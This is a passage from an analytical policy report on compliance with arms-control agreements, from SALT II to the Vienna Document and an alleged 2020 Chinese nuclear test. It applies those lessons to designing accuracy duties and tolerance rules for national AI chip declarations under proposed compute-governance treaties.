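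The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* makes nearly the opposite complaint about the 2020 edition, arguing that the Trump administration was using it to justify leaving treaties. It also points to thin evidence on nuclear testing. The 2020 edition assessed that Russia had conducted experiments with a nuclear yield, but said the United States did not know how many supercritical experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. On China, it said only that the United States could not rule out activities inconsistent with China's promise not to test.

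Critics also alleged political motives in the 1980s. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a 1985 press article, reported their view that American complaints about the ABM Treaty were meant to clear the way for Reagan's missile-defence programme. The Soviet admission of 1989 nevertheless confirmed the finding on Krasnoyarsk. A political motive is a good reason to examine a finding closely, but it does not show that the finding is false.

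The lack of public evidence is the most damaging criticism because it makes the others hard to settle. Governments have a legitimate reason to protect intelligence sources, and the classified annexes at least let the relevant committees of Congress examine the evidence. Other countries cannot examine it, and they see a report in which the United States judges both their compliance and its own. The 2025 edition found that the United States had complied with all its obligations.

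## Breaches of commitments that are not legally binding

A state that breaks a political commitment does not commit an internationally wrongful act, because it has breached no legal obligation. Other governments can still accuse it of non-compliance, stop honouring their own commitments under the same arrangement, and distrust its future promises.

Suppose the parties to the chip treaty had instead issued a joint statement that each "intends to declare" its AI chips every year. If a ministry's figure were 30,000 chips short, its government would owe no reparation. The other governments could ask for a corrected figure, but they would have no legal right to one.

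The other parties also need less justification to respond in kind, because doing so would not break a legal duty. Under the joint statement, any government could stop sharing its figures the next day without giving notice or proving that anyone had miscounted. But it could not break a binding trade agreement in response, because only a wrongful act justifies countermeasures. Article 60 does not apply either, since there is no treaty to suspend.

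### SALT II between signature and ratification

The United States and the Soviet Union treated SALT II, the second strategic arms limitation treaty, first as a source of legal duties and then as a political commitment. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty, which capped each side's long-range missile launchers and bombers, on 18 June 1979. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never approved the treaty.

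Signing a treaty does not usually make a state a party to it. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. Neither superpower was then a party to the Convention, but the State Department regarded the rule as customary law, according to *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (Bradley, 2007).

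Lawyers disagree about how much Article 18 forbids. Some think a signatory must obey the treaty's core provisions even before ratification. Bradley argues from the drafting history that the article forbids only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with or benefit from the treaty after ratification. He prefers this reading partly because a broad duty would let a president bind the United States by signature, without the Senate's consent.

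On Bradley's reading, a government that had signed a treaty capping chips could probably still buy 50,000 chips more than the cap allowed, because it could sell them before the treaty entered into force. Destroying its import records would be more serious, because without them it might never be able to make an accurate first declaration.

It is also unclear when the duty not to defeat SALT II ended. The White House said in 1984 that the United States had made clear in 1981 that it did not intend to ratify the treaty. Bradley dates the announcement to 1982, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig told senators that "we consider SALT II dead and have so informed the Soviets." Article 18 does not require formal notice, but a government can avoid this uncertainty by sending one, as the United States did in 2002 when it renounced its signature of the International Criminal Court treaty.

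The Soviet Union had not renounced SALT II, so on a literal reading its own duty continued. The White House considered that duty to have ended in 1981 too. This seems sensible, because a state can hardly defeat the purpose of a two-party treaty that the other side has abandoned.

### How the United States worded its charges

The United States and the Soviet Union kept observing SALT II through mutual promises. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that Carter promised in 1980 to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and that Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982 Reagan made a vaguer promise, to do nothing to "undercut" the agreement if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

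The January 1984 compliance report therefore divided some of its charges by date. It found that Soviet encryption of missile-test data had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment afterwards. It called the suspected deployment of a banned missile, the SS-16, a "probable violation" and divided that charge in the same way.

The legal part of the SS-16 charge looks weak on Bradley's reading of Article 18, since the Soviet Union could have dismantled the missiles once the treaty was in force. The charge over encryption is a little stronger, because the United States might never have recovered the data it missed from the early tests.

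The White House also used "violation" for commitments that had never been legally binding. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political document, called for advance notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 ground troops. The 1984 report found that the Soviet Union had given inadequate notice of a large exercise in September 1981 and so "violated its political commitment". A current report would call this non-adherence.

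SALT II let each side test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, for example, its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the load it could carry) differed from an older missile's by more than 5 per cent. The Soviet Union declared the SS-X-24 as its new type, then tested the SS-X-25 and denied that it was new.

American officials replied that the test broke the rules even if the missile was an existing type, as the Soviet Union claimed. The reentry vehicle carrying the warhead on an existing single-warhead missile had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, the total weight the missile could carry, so that nobody could quickly add more warheads. The one test for which the United States had data suggested that the SS-X-25's reentry vehicle was too light.

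The 1984 report called the missile a "probable violation" of the limit on new types. By February 1985 the finding had changed to a violation, without the word "probable", according to Reagan's message in the Reagan Library (1985).

Encrypting missile test data made such charges harder to settle, because the data would have helped to show a missile's weight and load. In December 1985, in remarks quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*, Reagan conceded that some of the violations did not appear to have major military significance. But he said that "all deliberate Soviet violations are equally important", whether they broke legal obligations or political commitments, because they cast doubt on Soviet commitment to arms control. He therefore gave more weight to intent than to the legal status of the promise.

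### Crossing the limits with one bomber

In June 1985 Reagan gave the Soviet Union more time to correct the violations it could reverse. He had a missile submarine dismantled to stay within the limits and asked the Defense Department for options for a "proportionate response" to uncorrected Soviet violations, according to a statement in the Reagan Library (1985).

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. His statement (Reagan Library, 1986) cited the Soviet SS-25 missile, the encryption of missile telemetry and the Krasnoyarsk radar. He also called SALT II a flawed treaty that would have expired in December 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. Two old submarines were due to retire that summer, so the United States would remain "technically in observance" until it equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. He said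 he would take into account any Soviet change of course in those months.

The treaty allowed a total of 1,320 multiple-warhead missile launchers and cruise-missile bombers. When the bomber left its hangar in November, a member of the Arms Control Association said the United States had already exceeded the limit. The White House replied that the aircraft would not count until it joined its unit, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Within SALT Limits* (1986). In private, officials were less sure that the treaty settled the date. Poindexter's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* called the choice of date "somewhat arbitrary" and recommended Friday 28 November, partly to avoid clashing with NATO meetings in December.

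The bomber landed at its Texas base that Friday, putting the United States one aircraft above the SALT II limit of 1,320. An American official called this only a "technical violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Break SALT II Limit on Friday*. The excess was small but deliberate, and Reagan intended to convert more bombers without retiring anything in exchange.

The B-52 deployment that took the United States over the SALT II limits was not a legal violation, because the treaty had never entered into force, any duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties had lapsed, and Reagan had made his promise conditional on Soviet restraint. His critics argued that the decision was unwise. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported that Britain, West Germany, Canada and the Netherlands deplored it, and that Senator Sam Nunn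 thought the Soviet Union would gain more because it could produce missiles faster. An aide to another senator said the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers to stay within the limits, while the United States had dismantled 48.

The newspaper also reported that the administration had not accused the Soviet Union of deploying too many weapons. But a Defense Department paper attached to Poindexter's memorandum included that charge, so Soviet compliance with the numerical limits was in dispute.

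Reagan spoke of a proportionate response and time to correct violations, which resembles the law on countermeasures. But that law did not bind him, so he could abandon all the limits, including those the Soviet Union was keeping. In 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* had described a narrower option, in which the United States would respond proportionately to violations and voluntarily observe the other provisions.

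### Missing reports under the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document of 2011 is a political agreement among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). By 15 December each year, they are supposed to exchange data on their armed forces for the following year. They also share defence plans and budgets, and notify each other of at least one military exercise.

The State Department found in April 2025 that four states had not adhered to the document in 2024. All four had failed to supply their annual data.

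| State | Last annual data | Reason given | US response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | For 2020 | Conflict with Azerbaijan | Diplomatic contacts, which suggested it might accept activities with chosen partners |
| Kyrgyzstan | For 2014 | None reported | Talks with the foreign ministry and offers to build capacity |
| Russia | For 2022 | Other states had suspended their commitments towards it | Condemnation, and a demand that it end its invasion of Ukraine |
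| Uzbekistan | For 2003, filed late | None reported | Talks in Washington and offers to build capacity |

Armenia's reason resembles a plea of necessity, since a state in a conflict may not want to reveal its forces. The plea would have been hard to sustain under a treaty, because Azerbaijan, the other side in the conflict, adhered to all its commitments in 2024. But Armenia did not have to prove anything and announced a delay of unspecified length year after year.

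Several states had stopped implementing the document towards Russia because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia justified its own conduct as reciprocity. But Russia also withheld its data from states that had sent it theirs, so reciprocity does not explain all of its conduct.

Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan look more like states that have neglected the paperwork. Neither gave notice of any exercise, but an alliance press release announced those in Kyrgyzstan, and Uzbekistan openly held a two-week exercise with India. Kyrgyzstan was not connected to the OSCE's communication network. Helping such states is a reasonable response. Turkmenistan, another state with a poor record, filed its annual reports for 2024 and accepted inspections, although the State Department did not establish that outreach had caused the improvement.

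The Department also recalled a much graver failure in 2022, when Belarus did not give accurate and timely notice of the Russian forces gathering on its territory to attack Ukraine. That finding was still unresolved in 2025, and the Vienna Document gave the other states no legal remedy.

States needed no legal ground to stop sharing Vienna Document data with Russia, because the document is not legally binding. The United States did invoke a legal ground, a fundamental change of circumstances, to suspend the binding Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2023. It cited Russia's withdrawal from the treaty and its war in Ukraine.

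### The alleged Chinese nuclear test of June 2020

China has had a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests since 1996. China and the United States have both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but neither has ratified it, and the treaty is not in force. The State Department's April 2025 report identified no new problem with any testing moratorium, though it repeated older concerns about China and Russia.

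On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, alleged that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026), he said that China had prepared for tests of "hundreds of tons" and had used decoupling to hide its activities. Decoupling weakens the seismic signal, usually because the explosion is set off in a large underground cavity.

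DiNanno also said China's armed forces hid the tests because they knew the tests "violate test ban commitments". Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) took this to mean the moratorium. NDTV reported that China's embassy in Washington denied the charge and called it a pretext for American testing.

The CTBTO, which monitors the test-ban treaty, could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Its head, Robert Floyd, first said that it had identified no event matching a nuclear test that day. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. It can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level. Floyd said that these data alone were not enough to determine the cause with confidence.

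According to The Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said the same day that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but a single explosion. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, left three possibilities open: a test too small for the monitoring system to detect, a test that the system's analysts missed, or no test.

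On-site inspectors might have learned more, but the CTBTO can send them only once the treaty is in force, and the voluntary moratorium gives nobody a right to inspect.

A Chinese nuclear test might still have been unlawful. A public promise can bind a state that intends to be bound, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 about France's promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which bars a state from defeating the purpose of a treaty it has signed, could also apply to China, which has signed the test-ban treaty. After the Senate rejected that treaty in 1999, the Clinton administration maintained that the United States still could not test because it had signed. On Bradley's narrow reading of Article 18, one very small test might not defeat the treaty's purpose, although the state would keep what it learned from the test.

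The American response has not depended on settling these questions. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that Yeaw said in August 2026 that suspected Chinese testing justified preparing to resume American tests on an "equal basis". Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wanted technical talks on voluntary measures to detect very small tests, and warned that an American test would lead other states to test too. His proposal addresses the lack of evidence, whereas resuming American tests would not explain the events of 2020.

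### Whether political commitments suit early agreements

Governments can agree on a political commitment quickly, usually without asking a legislature to ratify it. SALT II is a fairly good example, because it could not get through the Senate but still shaped both arsenals for several years. A similar arrangement was possible when New START expired. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated that treaty, told senators in February 2026 that informally keeping its limits could still be useful, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Russia's foreign minister said Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did. Later that month, however, Yeaw said he knew of no such agreement.

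Early agreements also tend to contain mistakes. If the first chip declarations showed that ministries counted damaged chips differently, governments could revise a political text at their next meeting. A ministry would also have less reason to fear legal claims if it admitted an error.

Legal remedies often fail, as the American countermeasures under New START did. This weakens the main objection to political commitments, which is that they leave an injured state without a remedy. Uzbekistan, for example, has supplied no annual data for more than twenty years, and the United States can do little except encourage it. A binding treaty can still add a required notice period, a right of inspection and a rule on who decides disputes. The testing moratorium is weaker because it has none of these.

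A political commitment is therefore a reasonable start for an exchange of chip data, because a government that stops receiving figures can stop sending its own. The same applies to voluntary AI accords that involve only sharing information. A cap on chips is riskier, because a government that keeps to it gives up computing power it may not be able to buy back quickly. That government would want notice before a rival left, and a right to inspect the rival's data centres in the meantime.

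## Accuracy duties for AI compute declarations

No treaty in force requires a state to declare its AI chips, data centres or computing capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places international proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Any rule on mistakes in a compute declaration therefore has to come from drafts, or by analogy from laws that bind AI companies.

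### What states would declare

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI through its hardware. Seven include a register of chip locations, and five include reports on how the chips are used. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under monitoring through the declarations states make when they join an agreement. The paper assesses only technical feasibility, so it does not consider the legal effect of a wrong declaration.

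The proposals combine declarations with checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none leave. Data centres could also log what their chips do, to show that any unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few to complete a banned training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish checking declared uses from the harder task of showing that there are no undeclared ones.

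Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a full draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. It covers any cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Each party would have to declare:

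- **Chips and sites.** Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, a party submits a register of its covered clusters. It gives the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The party must then provide an "updated and accurate" register at least every 90 days.
- **Movements.** A party gives 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, at home or abroad, and an international technical body must approve it.
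- **Uses.** A party reports any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation.

Because the register must be accurate, a wrong chip count would probably breach an obligation of result. The figure for training compute need only be an estimate, so a careful one could comply even if it proved wrong. For chips outside covered clusters, parties are required only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters.

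### How the MIRI draft treats errors

The MIRI draft sets no margin of error for the register, no period for correcting it and no rule on whether fault matters. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues distinguish clusters that a government accidentally overlooked from those it deliberately concealed, and consider concealment the more critical problem. But the treaty articles make little use of this distinction. Article X bans "deliberate concealment measures" only where they impede satellites and other national means of verification. It also protects whistleblowers who report falsified declarations, but no article separately bans falsification.

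If another party raises a concern, the government in question has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. An Executive Council can then find a "violation", but the draft does not distinguish violations by severity. The Council can respond with anything from extra monitoring to a call for sanctions or an order to give up hardware. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself.

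Intent matters more for the most serious response. The draft lets a party sabotage or attack AI facilities as a last resort, but only on credible evidence of activities aimed at developing superintelligence. A miscount alone would not meet that test. However, the attacking state would judge the evidence before the attack, and the Council would review the attack afterward.

The deadlines also look too short for an honest government to meet. Scher and colleagues expect domestic searches to register clusters of about 100 chips by day 100, and those of about 16 only in the second year. But the register of all covered clusters is due on day 120, so a diligent government could be in breach from its first declaration. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, and they have left for later the annexes that could fix this problem.

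### How honest errors arise

Some errors come from converting different chips into a common unit. The draft uses "H100-equivalents". An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying the two gives a score of 15,824. For any other chip:

H100-equivalents = (trillions of operations per second × bit length) ÷ 15,824.

The declared speed must exclude "sparsity", a technique that skips some zeros and can double the advertised speed. Nvidia's advertised figure for the H100 with sparsity is 1,979 trillion operations per second, so a clerk who copied it would declare twice the correct speed for each chip.

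The bit length used to measure speed can also change the number of H100 equivalents. Suppose a new chip performs 1,978 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 11,868 trillion on 4-bit numbers. It counts as two H100s by the first speed and three by the second. The draft does not specify which to use, so one honest ministry could report 10,000 of these chips as 20,000 H100 equivalents and another could report 30,000.

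MIRI's register lists chips by type and number, so a conversion error would mainly affect which clusters appear in it. If a treaty instead required a single figure for national capacity, the same error would make that figure wrong. It would be safer for states to declare physical chips by type and let the inspectorate do the conversion.

Split ownership can also leave a covered cluster unreported. Three companies might each keep one eight-chip server in the same rented building. The draft gives three such servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster, but if the ministry asks companies to report only clusters of more than 16 chips, none of them will report, because each has only eight.

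The table lists some other likely errors and a rule that could prevent each one.

| Source of error | How it happens | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in transit | The exporter has removed them from its books and the importer has not yet added them | The sending state declares them until the buyer confirms receipt |
| Chips awaiting installation | The ministry counts only servers that are running | Count chips from arrival, whether or not they are switched on |
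| Broken chips | A company deletes failed chips from its inventory | Count them until inspectors certify their destruction, as in the MIRI draft |
| Leased capacity | The owner and the customer both report the chips, or each leaves it to the other | The operator of the building reports them |
| Different cut-off dates | Chips cross a border between two states' counting days | All states count on the same day |

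If one state counts its chips on 31 March and another on 30 June, 5,000 chips that move from the first to the second in May will appear in both registers. If they move the other way, they will appear in neither. The MIRI draft sets a maximum interval between registers but no common counting day.

Public data leave the starting point uncertain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Even when the owner is known, the building that houses the chips may not be. Governments should be able to trace more chips because they can demand sales records, but those records will not include where smuggled chips went. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

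### Fault and materiality in AI statutes

Three recent laws on AI companies show different ways to treat false or inaccurate information. None of them requires a national chip declaration.

Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), the Commission may fine providers of general-purpose AI models who "intentionally or negligently" break the rules. Grounds include supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026.

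The Commission is more lenient about estimates of training compute. Its July 2025 guidelines accept any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin is reasonable because companies often have to estimate compute, but it causes difficulty near a legal threshold. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be within the margin even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

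California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban exempts statements that were both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless developer is not protected. American courts usually treat a false statement as material if it could influence the decision of whoever relies on it. By that test, an error in a chip declaration would be material if it could change where inspectors go, even if it fell well short of a material breach of the treaty.

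New York's legislature chose a narrower rule in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. Large developers could not "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents the Act required. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act closer to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The supplier whose software fault dropped 3,750 servers from its returns would not be liable under a ban on knowing falsehoods. Under a rule like California's or the EU's, the outcome would depend largely on whether a careful company would have caught the fault.

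Penalties can also be too small to deter violations. SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 30,000 would cost roughly $940 million. A $1 million fine is about 0.1% of that, and would do little to deter a company that wanted to hide that many chips.

### What the White House accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most prominent voluntary accord of the year. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a single page with four layers of controls and audits. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator,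 and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord does not deal with compute declarations.

These promises concern how models behave, not how many chips a company has or where it keeps them. The accord creates no duty to report a number, so it needs no margin of error or correction period. It also does not define a breach or set penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass quite different audits.

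The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. External auditors could one day check chip inventories, but the US government would still need legal power to collect the figures before it could declare them.

### Three designs for an accuracy duty

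Negotiators could hold the state strictly responsible for errors in its figures, require it only to take due care, or combine strict responsibility for the state with penalties for companies at fault. The table compares the likely effects.

| | Strict duty on the state | Duty of due care | Strict duty on the state, fault-based penalties on firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What other parties must prove | The figure was wrong | The figure was wrong and the state's checks were inadequate | The figure was wrong; the state's own regulator must prove a firm's fault |
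| Who bears the uncertainty | The declaring state | The other parties | The declaring state, which can pass some of the cost to firms at fault |
| Record-keeping | Useful for avoiding errors, but no defence | Essential, because records show care | Firms keep records to show care, and the state uses them to check returns |
| Candour | Correcting a figure admits a breach | Correcting a figure is safer if the checks were good | Firms can report innocent errors without a fine |
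| Wilful ignorance | No legal benefit | May succeed if others cannot see how the state checked | No benefit to the state, and negligent for a firm |
| Willingness to sign | Lowest where private firms own many chips | Highest | In between |

If the state has a strict duty to declare accurately, the other parties can prove a breach without seeing the ministry's files, as with any obligation of result. But it also gives governments a reason to hide their mistakes. A ministry that finds in June that its March figure was 5,000 chips too low would have to admit a breach to correct it, and might never be caught if it stayed silent. Good inspections reduce that temptation, but a strict duty still needs some reward for governments that correct themselves.

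Under a duty of due care, a government that searched properly but missed a warehouse of smuggled chips would not be in breach. This protection would probably attract more signatories. But it could leave the other parties with an inaccurate register and no breach to allege, so the treaty would need a separate duty to correct errors. A ministry might also put more effort into documenting its checks than into making them effective. To prevent this, the treaty could list minimum checks, such as comparing declarations with customs records and counting chips at randomly chosen sites.

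A strict duty on the state, combined with fault-based penalties on firms, leaves each question to those who can answer it. Other governments can check a declaration's accuracy against what inspectors find, but they cannot easily investigate whether a company abroad was at fault. The company's own regulator can demand its emails and question its staff. Fining firms even for innocent errors would give them a reason to hide any they discovered later. Penalties for negligence also have some of this effect, so the law should reduce the fine for a firm that reports its own mistake before anyone asks.

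Penalties on firms have two weaknesses. A government may treat its own companies leniently, especially if they are important to its AI industry. The treaty could require it to report how it dealt with each serious false return, though this would expose leniency more than prevent it. Fines would also have little effect on data centres run by the army or an intelligence agency. The state would remain responsible for the figures for those sites, but it would have to discipline its own officials.

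For chips in known data centres, a strict duty on the state with fault-based penalties on firms seems the best of the three. Due care is a better standard for finding small or smuggled clusters, because no ministry can guarantee that it has found them all. The MIRI draft already includes a similar standard, "reasonable efforts", for loose chips. Negotiators could extend that standard to covered clusters that a government did not know about, while keeping the strict duty for clusters that companies have reported.

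### Supporting clauses

**Tolerance bands.** The test ban's allowance for slight overshoots and Kyoto's percentages both dealt with quantities that were hard to predict or measure. Chips are easier to count, and a percentage band would let large states omit too many. At 3 per cent, a state with 1,000,000 H100s could leave 30,000 undeclared. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, those chips could reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours.

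A better band would depend on what the missing chips could do. On the same assumptions, 100 H100s would need about 117 days to reach the banned level, longer than the 90 days between registers. A limit of 100 chips is probably unrealistic as a test of breach in a country with a million chips, but it could work as a test of how serious an error is. The country would still have to correct a smaller error, but the other parties could not treat it as material unless it was deliberate or part of a pattern.

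**Correction periods.** A treaty could give a state 30 days from discovering an error in its declaration to correct it, and provide that a complete correction within that time will not count as a material breach. This protection should not cover an error that the state discloses only after inspectors have asked about the site. Otherwise a government could hide chips and admit to them only when it was about to be caught. The state should also leave the chips where they are until inspectors have seen them, and explain how the error happened.

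The MIRI draft allows five days for clarification. That may be long enough to answer a question about one data centre, but a national recount would take longer. A treaty could require access to the disputed site within days and allow a few weeks to submit the corrected total.

Alongside the ordinary duty of accuracy, a second clause could prohibit a state from submitting a declaration that it "knows to be false" and from deliberately avoiding information that would show the truth. The clause should specify that the state knows what any official responsible for collecting or checking the figures knows. If only the signing minister's knowledge counted, officials would have a reason to keep bad news from him.

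A treaty that lists refused inspections and undeclared sites above a certain size as material breaches could also list knowingly submitting a false declaration and failing to correct a significant error within the agreed period. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation, and that other states could presume such a refusal indicates a substantive violation.

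The item on large sites is the hardest to agree on because it could make an honest omission a material breach. An undeclared site is equally dangerous to the other parties whatever the government's motives, but they could reasonably accept an exception for a state that reports the site itself and opens it to inspection at once. A fixed threshold would also tempt a cheat to build several sites just below it, so the clause should add together sites that a government or company has split up to stay under the threshold.

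The list will settle few disputes if the accused state can veto a finding. If the United States and China insist on a veto, the treaty could at least require inspectors to publish their count alongside the declared figure. Each party would then have the same facts when deciding whether to invoke Article 60.

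## A worked case of an under-declared chip inventory

A state that declares 1,000,000 AI chips when it has 1,030,000 is wrong by only 3 per cent, but in three months the undeclared chips could do more than nine times the computation of a banned training run. The state is in breach whatever caused the error, but the cause affects how strongly the other parties can reasonably respond and, on one reading of Article 60, whether the breach is material.

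The treaty, the state, its companies and both counts in this case are invented, but the chip speeds and the research on scattered training are real. Under the treaty, each party "shall declare the number and location of the AI chips on its territory", which is an obligation of result. A party may not carry out or permit an unapproved training run above 10^25 operations, and it must admit inspectors on request. The treaty has many parties and sets no margin of error, correction period or definition of material breach, so general international law applies.

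All the chips are H100s or similar. A million is a plausible number for a country, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025.

### How many missing chips it takes to matter

In its guidelines for AI companies, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula for estimating the computation used in training:

C = N × L × H × U,

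where N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. To find how many chips a run needs, one rearranges it:

N = C ÷ (H × U × L).

An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,250 chips. The 30,000 missing chips could perform about 9.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, or complete one banned run in less than ten days.

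If the treaty had tolerated errors of up to 5 per cent, the state would have passed, as it would have under Kyoto's 7 per cent limit on adjustments. It would fail a test of capability, because it left out about nine times as many chips as a banned run needs. A small country that has 50,000 chips and declares 47,000 would fail the 5 per cent test, with an error of 6 per cent, but pass the capability test, because 3,000 chips could not quite complete a banned run in 90 days. The percentage test is therefore harder on the country whose missing chips could do less.

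The 3,250-chip threshold is a convention, like the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium. Baker and colleagues give no precise number of chips for large-scale computing, because a slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time. The calculation also assumes that the missing chips are used alone. A government could combine them with declared chips whose activity it had misreported, so an omission below the threshold could still be harmful.

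### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time. The speeds for other chips, and the 740-day limit, come from Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

| Assumption | Chips needed for 10^25 operations | Operations 30,000 chips could perform |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 3,250 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| 30% utilisation | 4,330 | 6.9 × 10^25 |
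| 50% utilisation | 2,600 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 30 days | 9,750 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 740 days | 395 | 7.6 × 10^26 |
| A100, an older Nvidia chip | 10,300 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| GB200, a newer Nvidia chip | 1,430 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| H100 using 8-bit numbers | 1,620 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

The missing chips could complete a banned run in every row, but this may not hold if several assumptions change together. About 140 GB200s running at 50 per cent utilisation for 740 days would be enough, while a 30-day run on A100s at 30 per cent utilisation would need about 41,000 chips, more than are missing.

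The length of the training run makes the most difference. A hidden cluster can keep running after the next declaration is due, so its run need not end within the ninety days that would suit a treaty with quarterly declarations. There is a practical limit, because a very long run loses out to one that starts later with better chips, better software and more money. Rahman puts this limit at about four and a half months today. Under a treaty that slowed progress, it would be about 740 days, because old chips would stay useful for longer. Such a treaty would therefore need a lower threshold for missing chips.

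The last row matters because chips run faster on less precise numbers. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. If the invented treaty does the same, calculations for its threshold should use the H100's 8-bit speed, which halves the number of chips needed to reach it.

The level at which the treaty bans training matters even more. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would prohibit training above a set level, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Reaching 10^24 in 90 days takes about 325 H100s, and reaching 10^27 in the same time takes about 325,000. The missing 30,000 would need two years and eight months to reach 10^27. But the two proposals that set the ban at 10^27 also require a licence above 10^25, so the missing chips could still be used to evade the licence requirement.

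### Whether scattered chips count like one cluster

If the 30,000 chips are in hundreds of buildings, the state may argue that no single site could complete a banned run, but this argument is weak if one owner controls all the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares splitting a training run to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. In one model it describes, a developer could disguise a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations as 58 runs of 10^22 each.

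Developers can train one model at many sites by giving each site its own copy to train for a number of steps, then averaging the sites' changes. This needs much less communication than ordinary training, but the copies diverge between rounds of averaging, which wastes some of the computation.

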